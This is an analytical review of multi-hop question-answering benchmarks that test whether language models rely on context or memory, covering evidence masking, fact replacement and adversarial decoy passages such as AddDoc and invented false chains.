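When a text benchmark is built on Wikipedia, it is hard to rule out that models answer from memory, but questions about a particular half-hour video are harder to answer from training. *TraceAV-Bench* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,200 multiple-choice questions on 578 videos averaging 35 minutes. A typical question needs 3.68 pieces of evidence, from the picture or the soundtrack, spread over 15 minutes. To screen out questions that common sense could settle, the researchers gave each one to Gemini 2 Flash without the video and dropped any it got right.

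They masked a hop by replacing its part of the video with black frames and silence. They tested each question with the full video, with one randomly chosen hop masked, and with all its hops masked. The scores below are percentages averaged over four open models. Random guessing scores about 20% rather than 25%, because some questions have more than one correct option and a model must choose exactly the right set.

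| | Full video | One hop masked | All hops masked | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 general tasks | 43.8 | 28.9 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| 3 tasks with a false premise | 54.5 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 20.4 |

On the general tasks, masking one hop lowered accuracy in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma 4-E4B on a task that asks when an event happened, where its accuracy was already below chance before masking. Masking all the hops lowered accuracy further in all 48 combinations.

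Accuracy would fall a second time even if a single moment were enough to answer the questions, contrary to what Feng and colleagues argue. If one of about 3.7 hops held the whole answer, masking a random hop would hide it about a quarter of the time, and masking every hop would always hide it. The size of the first fall is better evidence that the questions need more than one hop. On the general tasks, accuracy fell by 15 points when one hop was masked and by 22 when all were. The first fall was about two thirds of the total, but it would have been about a quarter if a single hop were decisive. It looks as if two or three of the hops in an average question were each essential.

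This estimate assumes that the whole loss came from missing evidence, but the experiment had no control in which the researchers blacked out an equally long stretch of unneeded video. In addition, all four models have identical scores after masking on two of the 12 tasks, counting events and finding the time of an event. On both tasks, the scores work out at 54 correct answers with one hop masked and 47 with all hops masked. Four different models are unlikely to agree so exactly by guessing, and Feng and colleagues offer no explanation, so those eight combinations of model and task deserve little weight.

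The other 40 still show the same pattern, and the drop to near-chance accuracy is much larger than the drop deletion causes on Wikipedia questions. However, the models tested were not strong. The best of them scored 48% on the general tasks with the full video. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% but was not included in the masking experiment.

### Masking Wikipedia so that each page leads to the next

In the experiments so far, the experimenter decides which evidence the model receives. An agent that searches for its own evidence may fail to find a fact, and must then detect that failure. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark that tests this on a masked copy of Wikipedia.

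One question in WebDetective is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" An ordinary multi-hop question would give the route by asking for the husband of the stepmother of Cornes's brother. Here the agent has to find the route itself, from Kane's page to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband Graham. The masking hides each person until the agent has opened the previous person's page, so the agent can't skip the chain by searching for Graham's name.

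The benchmark has 200 such questions. To check that every hop was needed, Song and colleagues tested each candidate question on a large Qwen model. A question passed only if the model failed when given the question alone, succeeded with all the evidence sentences, and failed again whenever any one of them was missing. People then checked the questions that passed.

The scoring accounts for facts an agent already knows. If the agent never opened the page for a hop, the experimenters test whether it knows the fact anyway, with a prompt such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___?" They count an agent as having enough knowledge if its pages and memory together cover the chain, or if another model can answer the question from the pages it visited. Two further F1 scores depend on this judgment. The first measures refusal, combining how often the agent declined when it lacked the evidence with how often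 its refusals were justified. The second measures use of the evidence on questions the agent should have been able to answer.

The table gives results for five of the 25 systems, in per cent. The last column is the refusal F1 that an agent would get by gathering the same evidence and then declining every question. Its values are calculated from the second column and are not scores from the paper.

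| Model | Had enough knowledge | Correct answers | F1 for using evidence | F1 for refusal | Refusal F1 if it always declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 34.7 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 56.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 45.0 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 50.5 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 44.5 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 41.3 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 62.5 |

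GPT-5 lacked the evidence on about a fifth of the questions and almost never declined appropriately. Doubao-1.6-Flash has the highest refusal F1, but *Demystifying Deep Search* overstates this result by describing the model as aware of its own weakness. Refusing is right more often for an agent that often retrieves too little evidence, which makes a high refusal F1 easier to get. Every system scored lower than it would have by refusing every question. GPT-5 scored so much lower that it must have seldom declined. Grok-4 scored only slightly lower, and its score doesn't show whether it declined on the right questions.

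No system scored above 56.2 for using evidence, even though several had enough knowledge for more than 70% of the questions. So in an experiment that only deletes passages, some wrong answers that seem to result from a missing passage may instead occur because the model failed to combine facts it already had. All 25 systems date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced most of them.

### When the answer stays the same

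These tests all judge a model by its reply, so they can't detect an effect of missing text that leaves the reply unchanged. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, look at what happens just before the reply. They studied context compression, in which software shortens a long text before a model reads it, to save computation. Suppose compression drops the sentence "Drive on the right" from a travel guide to the United States. One model may still answer "the right" out of habit, while another model given the same shortened guide answers "the left". Lei and Liu call the first case silent evidence loss, meaning the evidence is gone but the answer is the same.

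The main test ran four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. One condition deleted a supporting sentence, and the other deleted an unneeded sentence with the same number of tokens from the same paragraph. In preliminary data, neither deletion changed the answer in 63% to 78% of cases. On MuSiQue's pairs of complete and unanswerable contexts, each model gave the same correct answer with the unanswerable context for 18% to 22% of the questions it answered correctly with the complete one.

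A language model chooses the first word of its answer by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. The reply reveals only which token came out on top. Lei and Liu compare the entire list of scores before and after the deletion. If r is the correlation between the two lists, then

SELD = 1 − r

so the value is 0 if the pattern of preferences is unchanged and grows as the pattern shifts. Correlation ignores any change that raises, lowers or stretches all the scores evenly. A model that becomes less confident but keeps the same relative preferences therefore still gets 0.

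A detector passes a pair if it gives a higher value to deleting the supporting sentence than to the control deletion. Random guessing would pass half the pairs. The next table covers only pairs in which the answer never changed.

| Method | Pairs passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparing the answers | 50.0 |
| Drop in the probability of the original answer | 53.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions | 70.3 |
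| Rating the deleted sentence's relevance to the question, without running the answering model | 75.7 |
| SELD | 82.7 |

Comparing the answers gives 50% here by definition. Jensen–Shannon divergence does worse than SELD because the few most likely tokens dominate it, and those tokens did not change. Most of the trace is in tokens that the model is very unlikely to output. SELD's result barely changed when Lei and Liu left out the 1,000 most likely tokens.

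In the deletion experiments, a sentence may have affected the model even when deleting it didn't change the model's first choice, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence. Memory doesn't explain most of the unchanged answers in these small models. In 751 cases, the answer stayed the same even though the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of the linking entity. With no context at all, the models answered correctly in only 87 of these cases. Larger models remember far more, so that proportion may not apply to them.

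In the fourth row of the table, a program that reads only the question and the deleted sentence scores within seven points of SELD, and for the smallest model the difference could be chance. A supporting sentence is usually about the subject of the question, so deleting it may shift a model's scores because the topic has changed, whether or not the model was using the fact. SELD therefore can't show that a model joined two facts, or where an answer came from if it survived the deletion. It also treats the annotated sentences as evidence, although the remaining text may sometimes be enough to answer the question without them.

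Lei and Liu's method needs the original context and the model's full list of scores, which restricts it to models that users can run themselves. Simply comparing answers is far better at detecting that an answer has been lost, so they recommend using both. The evidence is weakest for correct answers that survive in MuSiQue's unanswerable contexts, where a model most clearly did without a fact from the text. There were only 141 such questions, and SELD led Jensen–Shannon divergence by 9.1 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.5 to 19.6.

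## Replacing the facts in CRiT-QA and MemoReason

Replacing facts shows more clearly than deleting them whether a model is answering from memory or from the text, because the two then lead to different answers. In the Spy Hunter example, memory leads to "Adam Dawes" and the altered text leads to the invented "Helen Marsh".

Researchers choose between two designs. In one, they replace names such as Spy Hunter, Bally Midway and Adam Dawes with made-up ones in both the question and the passages, so the text no longer connects with anything the model learned in training. The score then measures how well the model can answer from the text alone. In the other design, they keep the familiar names and change the facts about them. If the text is changed so that Helen Marsh remade Spy Hunter, it contradicts what the model may know, and the score also depends on whether the model follows the text rather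 than its memory.

Older models often answered from memory when the facts they were given had been changed. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 100 two-hop science questions with eight options each. Zhang replaced the correct answer in the supporting facts with one of the wrong options. The model scored 97% with the true facts and 75% with the altered ones. In 20 of the 25 questions it missed with altered facts, it chose the original answer, which was easy to pick because it was still among the options.

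*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a one-sentence premise. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise repeated something they knew, and about 50% of the time, which is chance, when it contradicted what they knew. These questions are odder than passage questions, though. For example, given the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand, the model must decide whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. It has to give up one remembered fact while relying on another, that cacti grow in deserts, and it isn't told which remembered facts to keep. A "no" therefore isn't clearly a failure to use the context.

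### The same sentences with invented names

In *SynthWorlds*, the cleanest test of invented names, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took connected facts from Wikidata, gave every named entity a made-up name of the same kind, and had a language model write documents from the renamed facts. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then put the real names back to produce a second copy. The sentences are otherwise the same, so any clumsiness in the generated text affects both copies. The 1,200 questions in each copy need two to four hops, and every hop uses a different document.

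With no documents, the six models scored about 20 F1 on the real-name questions and almost zero on the invented ones. Gu and colleagues then gave the models all the supporting documents, plus enough distractors to bring the total to ten. The models then did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Unfamiliar names don't seem to make it harder for a model to join facts across documents once it has them.

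The advantage of real names came back when the models had to search for the documents. With a single search per question, the lead on real names was larger than with no documents, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the lead was smaller than with no documents, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively, but it didn't disappear. The search also found fewer of the needed documents in the invented copy. An experiment that renames entities and lets a model find its own passages therefore measures the effect of renaming on both the model and the search.

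### Several values for one blank

In *PRGB Benchmark*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try several replacements, because a single one may happen to be easy or hard. Their Placeholder-RAG benchmark is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. They start from a fact made up of an entity, a property and a value. A language model writes a document about the entity with a placeholder for the value. The experimenters fill the placeholder with three different values of the same type, such as three dates, ask the question with each one, and average the scores.

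Qwen2.5 models of several sizes answered around 30% of the items correctly with some replacement values and wrongly with others, although nothing else in the item changed. A benchmark that makes only one replacement per question would score those items partly by luck. The experiment doesn't show why the value mattered, but some values may clash with what a model remembers and others with the rest of the document.

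The second kind of clash is easy to find. One published example is a question about when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The correct document gives 9 November 1786. In a distractor, Bobby McFerrin, an American singer born in 1950, performs it on 7 October 1783, and GPT-4o answered with that date. Tan and colleagues checked by hand for inconsistent substitutions, but only in the roughly 30% of items that several strong models had failed under the easiest conditions. The check would have missed an absurd date that did not stop those models from answering correctly.

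The best model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 94.9% on the English items that require finding one fact among distractors and 76.1% on those that require reasoning from the documents. The results include no matching scores for the original values, so they show how well models handle replaced facts but not how much the replacement lowered scores.

### How CRiT-QA rewrites a MuSiQue question

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, do have such a comparison. They start from MuSiQue because its makers split every question into its hops. A language model does the rewriting in four steps. The question "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" can serve as the example, with invented replacements:

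1. Keep the supporting passages and turn the hops into a chain of subject, relation and object. Here *UHF* was distributed by Orion Pictures, and Orion Pictures was founded by Mike Medavoy.
2. Replace every object with a fictional one and carry it into the next hop. If the distributor becomes Calder Films, the second hop starts from Calder Films and ends with a made-up founder.
3. Rewrite the supporting passages to fit the new chain, changing sentences and structure where necessary, and work out the new answer.
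4. Write as many false chains as the question has hops. Each leaves the true chain at a different hop and uses objects of the same type, and each new step gets a short passage of its own.

The question doesn't change, so *UHF* keeps its real name while its distributor does not. CRiT-QA therefore mixes the two designs. At the first hop, the text contradicts a fact the model may have learned in training. The later hops use invented names, such as Calder Films, about which the model has learned nothing.

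Yun and colleagues ran two models on each stage of the rewriting. They told the models to use only the context provided.

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B, EM | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, EM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 34.96 | 47.36 | 59.08 | 73.99 |
| Rewritten passages | 24.77 | 31.18 | 50.86 | 62.02 |
| Rewritten passages and false chains | 19.30 | 25.20 | 47.74 | 57.33 |
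| No passages | 0.00 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 1.74 |

Replacing the facts lowered Qwen's EM by 10.2 points and Gemini's by 8.2. Adding the false chains lowered them by another 5.5 and 3.1 points. The next section covers the effect of the false chains alone.

The zeros in the last row show that the invented answers can't be guessed. To measure how much memory had helped with the original passages, Yun and colleagues would have had to ask the original questions without passages and score the responses against the original answers. Jain and Garimella found that GPT-4o could answer 38% of MuSiQue's answerable questions without passages. Yun and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrong answers were the original, true ones, which would have shown how often a model answered from memory instead of from the passages.

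Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 44.27 on the full CRiT-QA in the main results but 47.74 in the stage-by-stage results. The lower score looks like the right one for the published test, because it matches the average of Gemini's scores on two-, three- and four-hop questions, weighted by how many of each are in MuSiQue's development set. With 44.27, the false chains would have lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1, which is more than they lowered Qwen's. So the stage-by-stage results aren't good evidence that the stronger model resists false chains better.

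The other problem is that the baseline may not match Yun and colleagues' description of it as the original question with only its supporting passages. Its scores match the main results for MuSiQue's development set to two decimal places, and that set normally has 20 passages per question. Either the main results also used only supporting passages, or the baseline included 16 to 18 distractors that the next stage lacks. In the second case, rewriting the passages also made the context much shorter and easier to search, so replacing the facts lowers scores by more than the 8 to 10 points measured. The second case is a little more likely, because an EM of 59% would be low for Gemini 2.5 Pro with only the supporting passages, but EM is strict enough that the first remains possible.

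### From two hops to four

Scores on the full CRiT-QA fall as the questions get longer. The table shows EM for five of the ten models.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.88 | 15.53 | 7.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.80 | 16.97 | 12.84 |
| GPT-4o | 43.84 | 36.71 | 31.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.52 | 39.74 | 31.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.89 | 45.13 | 40.74 |

Longer questions are harder because they have more facts to join, more rewritten passages that could contain errors, and more false chains. If each false chain needs a new passage for every hop from the point where it branches off, a two-hop question gets up to three such passages and a four-hop question up to ten. Yun and colleagues don't report scores by length for the unedited questions, so it is unknown how much of the fall comes from the editing.

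Accuracy also falls less from two hops to four than it would if errors came only from a fixed chance of a mistake at each hop. GPT-4o's 43.8% on two-hop questions corresponds to about 66% per hop, which would give 19% on four hops, but it scored 31.9%. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 20%, but it scored twice that. Many of the two-hop errors therefore seem to have a cause that doesn't grow with the number of hops. Possible causes are answers marked wrong because their wording differed from the reference, and questions that the rewriting broke.

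### Ten fictitious versions of each document

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) designed the *MemoReason* benchmark to rule out damage from rewriting. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each, for a total of 1,200 tasks. They marked every name, number and date in the text and replaced only those, producing ten fictitious versions of each document.

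Most of the work went into rules that keep the fictitious versions coherent. If a text has 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and lifespans must be plausible. An AI agent drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours, changing almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

Replacing the facts changes the answer to a third of the questions. For another third, the answer stays the same, although the document around it is fictitious. The rest ask for something the document doesn't contain, so the right response is to decline. In each third, a quarter of the questions only require finding a stated fact, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference.

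The table shows accuracy on all the tasks, then the change in points on the reasoning questions alone.

| Model | Real facts | Fictitious facts | Change where the answer changed | Change where it stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −8.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
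| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −7.8 | −6.0 |

The nine models each lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points overall. The headline figure of 15.7% is the largest single drop, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions whose answers changed. It is based on 100 questions and has an uncertainty range of 6.5 to 24.8 points.

The last two columns are more informative. All nine models lost accuracy on the reasoning questions whose answers changed, but only three lost a statistically significant amount on the questions whose answers stayed the same. If made-up names and numbers made a document harder to follow, accuracy should have fallen on the second group too. Familiarity seems mainly to help a model produce an answer that it could partly have known already. The two groups contain different questions, though, so this comparison is less clean than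 the one between the real and fictitious versions of a single question.

Models that reason at length also did worse when the facts were replaced. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out a chain of thought, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on real reasoning questions and by 12.6 on fictitious ones, so it lost 2.4 points more than Instruct did.

Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each document's names occurred in the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think. If memory is responsible for the loss, it should be larger for documents whose names occurred more often, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) and indistinguishable from zero. All 100 subjects are famous, so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect.

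### Half-replaced documents and remembered answers

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the entities, from 10% to 90%. This combines the two designs in the same documents, because a half-replaced document has many contradictions, such as real people with invented employers and real events with the wrong dates. Across the seven models tested, accuracy fell as the share rose to half, was lowest between 50% and 80% replacement, and then recovered slightly in six of the seven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% with real facts, 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at full replacement.

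The recovery was never more than 0.9 points, and Tighidet and colleagues don't treat it as statistically established. So contradicting a model's memory hurt performance at most slightly more than removing the familiar names did. Yamin and colleagues, by contrast, found that performance fell to chance with one-sentence premises.

The models also rarely gave the remembered answer. Tighidet and colleagues call the idea that models recall a stored answer instead of reasoning the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. If it were right, a model that fails on a fictitious document should often give the true answer from the real one. Their Shortcut Rate, meant to measure how often this happens, was between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions. Changing every name might keep a model from recalling the old answer, so they repeated the test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the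 numbers and dates. The rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2%.

These percentages understate the effect because the rate is averaged over all questions, and a question that a model never gets wrong counts as zero. On questions that only require finding a fact, six of the nine models have a rate of exactly 1.0%, with between 41 and 80 wrong answers each. One wrong answer in 41 would be 2.4%, so the 1.0% makes sense only as one question in a hundred.

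The published numbers still allow an upper limit on the share of wrong answers that were recalled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions, equivalent to six questions on which every wrong answer was the remembered one. With ten versions of each question, that is at most 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or under a fifth. The limit is lower for the other eight models. So the conclusion holds in a weaker form, that most errors on fully fictitious documents were not recalled answers, whereas four in five of text-davinci-002's errors were.

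Each MemoReason question is about a single excerpt, so the model never has to find a linking entity in one passage and look it up in another. Some questions take several steps, but they aren't multi-hop in the sense of MuSiQue or CRiT-QA.

### The objection to CofCA

MemoReason's design is partly a response to *CofCA*, in which Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the result into Chinese and back to change the wording, and had a language model write new two-, three- and four-hop questions about each passage. People checked the passages and questions. For comparison, they used 900 ordinary questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

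GPT-4 scored between 57.3 and 69.9 EM on the three ordinary benchmarks and between 42.3 and 53.1 on CofCA. Wu and colleagues attributed the gap to models having memorised Wikipedia. Tighidet and colleagues object that the real and fictitious questions are different questions, so the gap could come entirely from one set being harder. GPT-4's scores support this objection, since they differ by 12.6 points between HotpotQA and MuSiQue, both built on real facts, but by only 4.2 points between MuSiQue and CofCA's two-hop questions.

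A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues is less affected by this. They measured two-hop performance on another 300 HotpotQA passages after each stage of the rewriting. Averaged over six models, replacing the key phrases lowered EM by 5.6 points, and translating the passages into Chinese and back lowered it by another 2.6, nearly a third of the total drop. Translation should not change any facts, so the second drop must come from the new wording or from translation errors. It is unclear from the description whether the questions stayed the same at every stage, so the 5.6 points may partly reflect differences between questions.

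CofCA also contains evidence of shortcuts that can't depend on memory, because the models could not have seen its invented facts before. Wu and colleagues asked the models each two-hop question and its separate hops. GPT-3.5 got 31.0% of the whole questions right, but in more than half of those cases it got at least one hop wrong. GPT-4 got at least one hop wrong in 18% of the whole questions it answered correctly. In some of these cases, EM may have marked a hop answer wrong only because of its wording. In the rest, the model reached the correct answer without getting every hop right.

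In the main comparison in CRiT-QA, Yun and colleagues keep MuSiQue's questions and change the passages, so the objection about different questions doesn't apply. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,415 questions, nearly all of MuSiQue's development set. The objection does apply to their comparisons with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which they present as a trend, not a strict test.

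Tighidet and colleagues' second complaint, about benchmarks that regenerate their passages, does apply to CRiT-QA. A rewritten passage may differ from the original in sentence structure and in the position of the evidence, as well as in its facts, and the language model that produced CRiT-QA was free to change all three. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the generated text may have stylistic quirks that models could exploit, which would make the test too easy. They describe no human check for the opposite problem, a passage that does not support the new answer or still contains the old one. People had to change almost half of the drafted questions and answers in MemoReason, and that draft came from a stronger model than most of those in CRiT-QA's tests. Some of those changes must have been minor, but CRiT-QA very likely has some broken items.

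### How much of the drop is memory

Unfamiliar names alone probably explain little of the drop. Gu and colleagues found that they caused no loss when models had all the documents, and in MemoReason most models lost little on questions whose answers stayed the same. Names matter more when a model has to search for its own evidence, which CRiT-QA doesn't require.

Memory affects the results mostly by raising scores on the original questions. Models can recall some of those answers without the text, and replacing the facts removes that help. This would explain why the losses in MemoReason are concentrated on questions whose answers changed, and why Gu and colleagues found no loss, since their facts come from a wide sample of Wikidata rather than from 100 famous subjects. Memory seems to matter less as a source of wrong answers, at least for recent models told to use the text.

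Rewriting error is the hardest of the three to estimate. In CofCA, paraphrasing alone lowered scores by 2.6 points, even though people had checked the passages. If CRiT-QA's unchecked rewriting did at least as much damage, it accounts for perhaps a third of the 8 to 10 points that Gemini and Qwen lost when the facts changed, and possibly more. Most of the rest was probably lost because the models could no longer get help from memory. This is a rough estimate, because it applies single-document results to multi-hop questions and assumes that the unedited baseline was what Yun and colleagues describe.

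Experimenters could settle much of this by having the same language model rewrite the original supporting passages without changing any facts, then asking the original questions again. Any drop in performance would show the effect of rewriting itself, just as a control deletion shows the effect of deletion itself.

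## Adding false chains of evidence

CRiT-QA adds its false chains to passages whose facts have already been changed. A simpler experiment leaves the true passages unchanged and only adds misleading ones, so any drop in accuracy comes from a fault in either the model or the added passages.

### Decoys that match the question's words

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested for one shortcut, matching words in the question to words in a passage. One HotpotQA question asks which title the IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A reader is supposed to find out that the father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up his title, World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one of the ten passages mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a model can find the answer by looking for those words, without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal read 50 HotpotQA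 questions that have a linking entity, such as Peter Schmeichel in this example, and found this kind of shortcut in 26.

Their method, AddDoc, blocks the shortcut by adding decoys, passages in which the same words lead to a wrong answer. Another question asks where the company that Sachin Warrier, an Indian singer, once worked for as a software engineer has its headquarters. According to one supporting passage, Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services. According to the other, that company has its headquarters in Mumbai. AddDoc makes a decoy from the second passage in three steps:

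1. Copy the passage and replace the answer with a related word. The replacement comes from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". In a longer answer only one word changes, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
2. Replace the company's name with the title of a random Wikipedia article, here "Valencia Street Circuit". Otherwise the passages would support two answers, because Warrier's employer would have its headquarters in both cities.
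3. Add another passage that contains the title "Valencia Street Circuit", so that a model can't learn to spot decoys by their unfamiliar titles.

Each new passage replaces an ordinary distractor. The finished decoy describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited as a consulting firm in "Delhi, Maharashtra". A person might notice that the name is odd for a consulting firm and that Delhi isn't in Maharashtra, but a system that looks for the word "headquartered" now has two cities to choose from.

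Jiang and Bansal tested a recurrent network of the kind published with HotpotQA and their own version, which processes the question in two steps and learns to find the linking entity first. They also trained a copy of each to mark the supporting sentences. The table shows EM with four decoys for each supporting passage that contains the answer.

| Network | Ordinary context | With decoys | With decoys, after training on decoys |
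|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Standard, marks supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, marks supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The standard network lost almost 16 points. Jiang and Bansal left comparison questions unchanged, and these make up 21% of the test set, so the loss on the questions they changed was probably closer to 20 points.

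When the decoys turned a right answer into a wrong one, the standard network's new answer overlapped a decoy 96.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that the decoys caused the errors, though a little of the overlap is probably incidental. The network predicts the start and end of its answer separately, so some answers ran across several passages, and an answer that long would almost always overlap a decoy, whatever caused the error.

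Training on decoys recovered 11 of the 16 points the standard network had lost, and the networks that also marked supporting sentences then did about as well with decoys as without. Min and colleagues had seen a similar recovery when they trained their one-paragraph system on harder distractors. When Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of decoys, the trained networks lost only another 1 to 4 points. But the same method produced all the decoys, so the networks may have learned to recognise decoys made that way instead of learning to follow both hops.

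AddDoc also can't repair a question that one passage answers by itself. One question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* names her as director, mentions the debut and lists the producers. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last hop vague, so that it has few words to match. Their example of a good question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer. Min and colleagues had listed this question as a bad one, because only one actress in its ten paragraphs had held any government position. The vague wording makes both hops necessary only if the distractors include another office holder.

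### Altering one hop of the question

AddDoc starts from a supporting passage and does not use the way the question divides into hops. In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) start from the question and trace the chain from the entity it mentions to the answer. They then alter one hop and insert the result into the context as a misleading sentence. The models still have to answer the original question.

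The added sentence lowered EM for all three models tested. Altering one hop misled the models more than altering both, presumably because a sentence that keeps half of the question intact looks more like an answer to it. But a single sentence can't form a rival chain, since no other passage leads to it or from it.

### Building a complete false chain

Bhuiya and colleagues expected that isolated decoys would not fool large language models, so they gave each false chain its own linking entity, as with Road Blaster in the Spy Hunter example. Another of their questions is how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Human annotators had split it into two hops for an earlier study: which arena the team played its home games in, and how many people it seats.

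A program analyses the grammar of each hop, sets aside the thing the question asks for, and looks for a detail to change in the rest of the hop. In the first hop, it sets aside "arena" and picks "home" in "home games". Bhuiya and colleagues change modifiers like this one rather than the nouns they describe, because a new noun often makes the question meaningless.

If the detail is a name, GPT-4 generates another name of the same type. If it is an ordinary word, RoBERTa, a smaller language model, generates ten likely substitutes. The program discards any that are too close in meaning to the original or too unlikely in the sentence. Here "home" becomes "playoff".

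GPT-4 then gets the altered first hop, the second hop with the arena's name blanked out, and the true supporting passages, which it must not contradict. It makes up an answer to the first hop, inserts it into the second, makes up an answer to that, and writes a short encyclopedia-style passage for each hop. In the made-up passages for the Maineiacs example, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500 spectators. In the true passages, which stay in the context, it plays its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which seats 3,677. The question still asks about home games, so answering it correctly requires noticing the difference between "home" and "playoff".

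Two or four invented passages replace ordinary HotpotQA distractors, so the context still has two supporting passages and eight others. The invented passages are also shorter on average than the originals (81 words against 96), so a longer context can't explain a drop in accuracy.

### Scores with false passages added

The next table gives F1 on HotpotQA for five models. Four are language models that answered step by step after a few worked examples. The fifth is a Longformer that Bhuiya and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. The last four columns split the drop in F1 by the number of invented passages and by whether those passages connect to each other.

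| Model | Ordinary distractors | Invented passages added | Drop, two passages | Drop, four passages | Drop, linked | Drop, unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 14.8 | 34.4 | 17.6 | 23.3 |

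Every model lost 12 to 25 points overall. Llama-2-13B lost the fewest, about a quarter of its score, and GPT-3.5 lost about a third.

Four invented passages hurt the performance of all five models more than two did. The comparison isn't exact, because the two conditions used different questions. With ordinary distractors, the Longformer scored 81.0 on the questions that later got two invented passages and 85.1 on those that got four, while Llama-2-13B scored lower on the second group.

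Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4, the strongest model available to them, on only 250 questions because of cost. These all had linked passages with a changed name. GPT-4's score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two invented passages and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, even though GPT-4 had written the passages itself. GPT-3.5 had lost 35 points with four passages, compared with GPT-4's 14, but its figure comes from a broader mix of questions.

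Bhuiya and colleagues found that better prompting helped little. Self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, cut the drop from 19.4 points to 16.2 for Llama-2-13B and from 15.5 to 13.6 for Llama-2-70B. Adding an instruction to disregard irrelevant material reduced the drop slightly for the smaller model and increased it for the larger one.

### How much the link matters

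Two invented passages can form a chain, or they can be unconnected because they come from different altered questions. In the Maineiacs example, one passage of an unlinked pair might place the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena while the other gives the capacity of a different arena. If the false reasoning path itself misleads models, linked passages should hurt performance much more than unlinked ones.

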